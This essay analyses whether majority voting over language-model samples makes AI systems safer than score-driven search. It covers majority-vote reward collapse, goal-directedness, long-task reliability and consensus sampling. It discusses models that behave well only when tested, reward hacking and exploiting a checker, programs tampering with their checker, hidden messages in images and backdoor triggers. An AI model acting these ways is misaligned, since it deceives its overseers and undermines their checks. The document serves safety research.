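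A third approach is to take all the labels from a fixed copy of the original model. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, this made training much more stable, with about the same accuracy. But Wilson and colleagues found that although labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as labels from the current one, they produced updates that captured much less of what the model would have learned from the correct answers. Both findings could hold if fixed labels make learning slower but more stable.

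The effect of majority-vote rewards depends heavily on the starting model. Of the models Rahman and colleagues tested with these rewards, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra maths training, improved without a later collapse. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct earned higher rewards on maths as its accuracy fell. But majority-vote rewards did improve the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3.2-3B when the researchers first trained it on 43,500 maths solutions that included the full reasoning. The rewards didn't improve its accuracy when the solutions to the same problems left out the reasoning.

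Other proposals change the reward. Zhang and colleagues reward samples whose intermediate steps consistently point to their final answer. On MATH-500, their method scored within half a point of majority-vote rewards for the two 3-billion-parameter models they tested, so accuracy alone gives little reason to prefer it. *Co-rewarding* (2025) trains on rephrased questions as well as the originals. Its accuracy held steady on three Qwen models, while accuracy with ordinary majority-vote rewards fell sharply. Rephrasing may make collapse harder to reach, but it doesn't rule it out, because a model that always answers 0 would also agree with itself on rephrased questions.

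The same problem affects methods that reward only strong majorities. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if it passes a strict test of consensus, and also marks some answers as probably wrong. This should reduce the damage from narrow, unreliable majorities early in training, but a model that always gives the same answer would still pass any test of consensus.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish wrong labels caused by chance in a small vote from those that occur because the model's most likely answer is wrong. Their method makes smaller updates when the vote looks unreliable, and it matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 tests. It addresses only the chance errors, because it's generally impossible to tell from the model's own samples that its most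 likely answer is wrong.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round when agreement is the reward. Correcting this takes information from outside the model, so the paper uses an external tool to check answers so that a correct one can overtake the popular one. Part of the reward then comes from the checker, and training can exploit the checker's mistakes as well as the model's own.

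## Does voting instead of scoring stop a system from acting toward goals?

A majority vote over samples from a fixed model doesn't select answers for their consequences. But the model may already be acting toward a goal, or someone may carry out the actions its answers describe, and the vote counts those samples like any others.

### Five sources of goal-directed behaviour

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, lists five ways a language model could produce goal-directed behaviour:

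1. The model imitates a person or character who is pursuing a goal.
2. Someone uses the model to predict which actions would have led to a chosen outcome.
3. The model learns to reason about goals and consequences because this helps it predict text, and the reasoning carries over to other situations in unpredictable ways.
4. Developers use reinforcement learning to train the model to accomplish something.
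5. An outer loop uses the model to predict the consequences of many actions, then selects actions by those consequences.

Replacing a score with a vote removes only the outer loop. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) mentions one such loop, RAP, which plans by using a language model to predict the results of actions. If a system instead took whichever action the model generated most often, those predictions would no longer determine which action it takes.

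The other four shape the samples. If a prompt asks for the next move of a ruthless negotiator, most samples will suggest a ruthless move, and a ruthless move will win the vote. Christiano thought imitation was probably the most common of the five when he wrote the list. He also thought it wasn't much of a safety risk as long as the person imitated has good aims.

Voting can make things worse when the prompt specifies an outcome. Suppose a model has learned that 90% of schools trying to raise exam results add lessons, which produces a dramatic rise 5% of the time, and 10% alter the answer sheets, which produces one 60% of the time. Someone asks what a school with a dramatic rise did. The probability of each action is now proportional to

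$$P(\text{action}) \times P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{action})$$

which is 0.045 for lessons and 0.06 for altered sheets. A single sample names cheating 57% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 samples names it almost every time. No scorer ranked the two actions, because the prompt had already favoured the one that works.

Reinforcement learning also changes all the samples. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, it strengthens whatever internal patterns led to rewarded actions. Redwood calls a pattern a "motivation" if it favours actions expected to lead to a particular result. That result can be as minor as closing every bracket in a program, so a model can have motivations without having a coherent long-term goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. But we can measure how often a model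 takes a particular action, and voting makes its most common action more common.

Christiano considers goal-directed reasoning inside the model the most speculative of the five. He argues that a model has to choose what to compute and what to remember, and that choosing by predicted results may work better than following fixed rules. One reason for doubt is Vendrov's point that evaluating candidates uses up a network's limited computation. But Christiano also finds this possibility the most worrying, because a model with its own goal might deliberately behave well in tests.

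Voting would help little against a model that changes its behaviour when something in the prompt suggests that no one is checking. Every sample has the same prompt, so the model may change its behaviour in all of them.

### When the most common answer is a program

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* uses a story to argue that a model without any aims could still produce something that has them. The model in the story only predicts text. It has no wants and no memory between runs. When its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, it recommends buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, it replies with a short program that does three things:

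1. Ask the model for a list of ideas.
2. Ask the model for code to carry out each idea.
3. Run the code.

The model can give this answer using only the information that language models can write programs and that running many of them is a good way to try many ideas. It doesn't need a goal of making paperclips or becoming an agent. The essay concludes that the danger comes from how effective the answers are, and that agents are dangerous because they act on effective answers.

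Once someone has grouped the answers by approach, a vote returns the program only if enough samples suggest it. If the essay is right that such programs are good answers, they will probably become more common as models improve. A search that scored answers by the expected number of paperclips could find the program while it was still rare.

In the story, the owner reads the program and doesn't run it, so nothing happens. The essay then describes what might have happened if the owner had run it. The program might have crashed or placed a large number of orders. In the most dramatic version, copies of the program add shared memory and coordination until together they become a powerful optimizer.

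That version depends on a long chain of guesses. One commenter objected that the essay reads more like a story than an argument, and that planning is hard to separate from acting because an agent has to keep thinking as it carries out a plan. The essay's author replied that the model in the story produces actions one step at a time, but that being good at suggesting the next action is different from taking it.

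Another commenter expected that someone would run the code, and pointed to a tool that already let people control a command line through GPT-3. Researchers now routinely run code that models write. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* reports 1,000 runs in which models worked on software tasks with unrestricted access to a command line. In such a system, a program that wins the vote can run without anyone reading it. A person who reads the answer first can refuse to act on it, but ordinary advice also has effects when people follow it.

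The vote that chose the program no longer controls it once it is running. Each time the program calls the model, it gets a single sample unless it also uses voting. If the program compares results and builds on the best ones, it is a score-driven search, even though the loop that produced it used no score.

### Voting at each step of a long task

Voting can also make a system much better at reaching a goal that someone else has set. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, a single error ruins it, and the model gets each step wrong 1% of the time. The chance of finishing is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. If the system instead votes among five samples at each step, at least three must be wrong to cause an error. That happens about 0.001% of the time if the samples are independent, so the chance of finishing rises to about 99%.

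A million steps need a stricter vote. One option is to keep drawing samples until one answer leads every other by $k$ votes. If the correct answer has probability $p$ and all the wrong samples agree with each other, which is the worst case, the chance of completing $s$ steps without an error is

$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

| Method at each step | Chance of an error per step | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps | Chance of finishing 1,048,575 steps |
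|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 1% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| Majority of five | about 0.001% | 99% | 0.003% |
| Lead of four votes | about 0.000001% | over 99.99% | 99% |

Requiring a lead of four votes takes about 4.1 samples per step on average, fewer than the five used in a majority-of-five vote, because it draws extra samples only when the samples disagree. The lead needed for a given reliability grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need only a slightly larger lead.

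*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call gave the model a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned one move and the resulting position. The system kept sampling until one answer led by three votes, then passed the new position to the next call.

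The model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and it completed the puzzle without an error. The system also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Responses over about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. This filter is a kind of external check, but it doesn't depend on where a move leads.

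The strategy in the prompt directed the system toward the solution, and voting kept errors from derailing it. The system never compared moves by how close they brought the puzzle to completion. Voting could make the system just as dependable at a harmful task if it had a reliable strategy for that task.

However, this reliability depends on small steps that the model usually gets right. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested a similar system on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. With 11 pieces on each side, voting raised the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 14% to 76%. With 13 on each side, the puzzle takes only 195 moves, but the system never solved it, with or without voting.

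The reason was that o4-mini got a few positions wrong more than half the time. If the model picks the correct move 45% of the time and the same wrong move 55% of the time, voting until one move leads by three votes selects the correct move only 35% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten lowers this to 12%. This is systematic error again, and one such position is enough to make a long task fail. The hard positions differed between models, so combining votes from several models might correct some of these errors.

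The system also had no way to recover from a mistake, because each call received only the current position and treated it as correct. An agent that kept checking its progress could notice a problem and make a new plan. Voting at each step makes a system good at following a plan but doesn't make it adapt when the plan goes wrong.

Meyerson and colleagues have begun to use votes for planning too. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, they used some model calls to propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and others to vote on the proposals. If this worked more generally, a system could choose its own intermediate goals without an external score. The results were promising, but multiplication splits into clear parts much more easily than most work does. Many real tasks also include steps such as writing a report, and *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling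 of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) notes that voting doesn't work for long-form outputs.

Meyerson and colleagues argue that dividing work this finely could make AI safer. Small models could do most of it, and each call would include only a small part of the task, which would make the calls easier to audit and harder to coordinate toward some other goal. But a model given only one step may not detect that the whole task is harmful, which makes it less likely to refuse, so someone would still need to check the overall task.

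### Voting as a safeguard

The best argument for voting as a safety measure is the same arithmetic that makes long tasks reliable. If a model proposes a harmful action in 1% of its samples and the same safe action in the rest, a majority vote among five samples selects the harmful action only about 0.001% of the time. A score-driven loop makes the harmful action more likely if its scorer rates that action above the safe one.

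Voting can prevent a harmful action only if the vote happens before the action. If five agents each carry out a task and then vote on the result, the vote can discard a wrong answer, but it can't undo an email that an agent has already sent. Voting also makes a harmful action more likely if most samples propose it, just as it does with wrong answers.

Evidence from safety tests is mixed. In *SafeLawBench* (2025), voting improved average accuracy on a safety benchmark for 18 of 20 models but slightly lowered it for Vicuna-13B, a model with low accuracy. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested eight models on medical questions under three conditions. On average, voting changed every measure of safety and accuracy by less than half a percentage point, far less than giving the models carefully selected evidence did. The baseline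 was greedy decoding, which already avoids many rare outputs, so voting might have helped more relative to random samples.

### Consensus sampling

A vote among samples from one model can't protect against a goal that most of the samples share. One alternative is to compare several models and return only outputs that enough of them might have produced. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a way to do this that doesn't require outputs to match. It starts with $k$ models and assumes that at least $s$ of them are safe, without knowing which:

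1. Pick one of the models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the $k$ models gives that output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest of these numbers divided by the average of all $k$.
4. If it is rejected, try again, for at most $R$ rounds, and then decline to answer.

Suppose two of three models give a harmful output with probability 0.0001 and the third gives it with probability 0.5. Picking a model at random would return the harmful output about 17% of the time. With $s = 2$, consensus sampling accepts it 0.06% of the times it comes up, so each round has a 0.01% chance of returning it.

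If $U$ is any set of unsafe outputs and $p_{(i)}(U)$ is the $i$-th lowest probability that any of the models assigns to that set, Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe output}) \le R \cdot \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(U)$$

The risk is therefore at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. As with a quantilizer, the bound holds for every possible set of unsafe outputs, so no one has to define which outputs are unsafe. A quantilizer's bound, however, depends on the risk of its base model.

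The guarantee is useful only if the system doesn't decline too often, which requires the safe models to give similar probabilities to the same outputs. If each round has a probability $Z$ of accepting an output, the system declines with probability $(1-Z)^R$ after $R$ rounds. If two of three models are safe and share at least 20% of their probability, $Z$ is at least 0.1, so the system declines at most 35% of the time with 10 rounds and at most 1% with 44. The risk doesn't keep growing with more rounds, because it also can't exceed $1/Z$ times the average risk of the safest models, or ten times that average in this example.

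The bound on risk can hold even when most of the models are unsafe, but the bound on how often the system declines requires most of them to be safe. If only one model is safe, the others can force the system to decline every time. Even safe models' probability distributions may overlap very little on long texts, because there are many ways to word the same content. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better for yes-or-no decisions and other short answers.

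One test of consensus sampling used images, which can hide a message without any visible change. Two sources used the image model Janus-Pro-7B normally, while a third used the same model to hide a made-up credit card number. Across 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number. It declined to return an image 37% of the time with one round and never with four. The formula predicts 50% and about 6%, and the results are consistent with those rates given the small number of prompts. However, the two normal sources were the same model, so they agreed far more than independently built models would.

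Consensus sampling could help against a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, because an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than $k - s$ of the models. It gives much less protection against prompts that bypass the safety training of many models at once, or against a harmful goal that all the models learned from similar training. The guarantee also applies to only one prompt at a time, so the risk can build up over a long task.

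*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a version that declines less often. If it rejects every output, then with probability 1/2 it returns one of them instead of declining. The original guarantee relies on the system being able to decline, so it doesn't automatically cover this version.

### A strong search with a narrow score

A system can act toward goals without using a score. Scoring also doesn't always give a system goals about the world outside its task. For example, a chess program can search millions of positions for the best move, but it compares only legal moves and the board positions they lead to. More computing power makes it better at chess but doesn't give it a reason to distract its opponent.

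Proof search can be similar. Suppose 5% of a model's proofs include a note that flatters the reader but doesn't affect whether the proof is valid. A loop that returns the first proof a checker accepts will return a flattering one about 5% of the time, however long it searches. If a loop instead scores the same model's proofs by how convincing readers find them, and flattering proofs always score highest, best-of-100 returns a flattering one 99% of the time, because this loop, unlike the first, selects for an effect on people.

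An evolutionary search for proofs meets four of the five tests for an inference loop. It fails the one about effects in the world, because it doesn't select proofs based on what will happen after someone reads them.

A similar distinction comes up in the comments on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*. One reader pointed out that an extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood is highly optimized but harmless, since it is only a number. The author agreed, explaining that such a narrow domain leaves little room for anything dangerous. Searching for the best machine to make the measurement, or the shortest program that would get it made, covers a much wider range of possibilities.

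A proof search can have wider effects in two ways. If candidates are programs that run on the same computer as the checker, some may raise their scores by interfering with the checker, so the score no longer depends only on the proof. People may also use the result, as when a proof about a chemical process helps someone build a factory, even though the search didn't select the proof for that purpose.

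### Search inside a single sample

The contrast between voting and search is clearest when each sample is a quick guess. The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 often write thousands of tokens before answering, and in doing so they may try several approaches and choose among them. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes search inside one pass through the network from search across many passes. A single pass has a fixed length, which makes a powerful search difficult, but across many passes the model can use the text it has already written as memory.

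Pushkin and Abbé found some evidence that models look ahead. When asked for the next eight moves instead of one, both o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were more accurate on the hardest positions. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that a wrong first move leads to contradictions later on, which the model can detect and correct before it finishes. The improvement fits that explanation, but it doesn't show that the models compare many possible moves.

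If samples do contain a search, a vote may strengthen its effect. Take the example in which a quick guess gives A half the time and D once in a hundred. Suppose a reasoning model considers several such guesses in each sample and keeps the one it ranks highest, always ranking D first and A second. With ten guesses per sample, D is the final answer about 10% of the time, so a large vote still returns A. With 100 guesses per sample, D is the final answer 63% of the time, and a vote among 100 samples returns it more than 99% of the time.

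The ranking here comes from the model, so a developer who uses only majority voting might not notice any selection. Reinforcement learning could also have shaped that ranking around whatever earned a reward in training. Drawing single samples on realistic prompts would show how often D appears, but could miss the problem if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.
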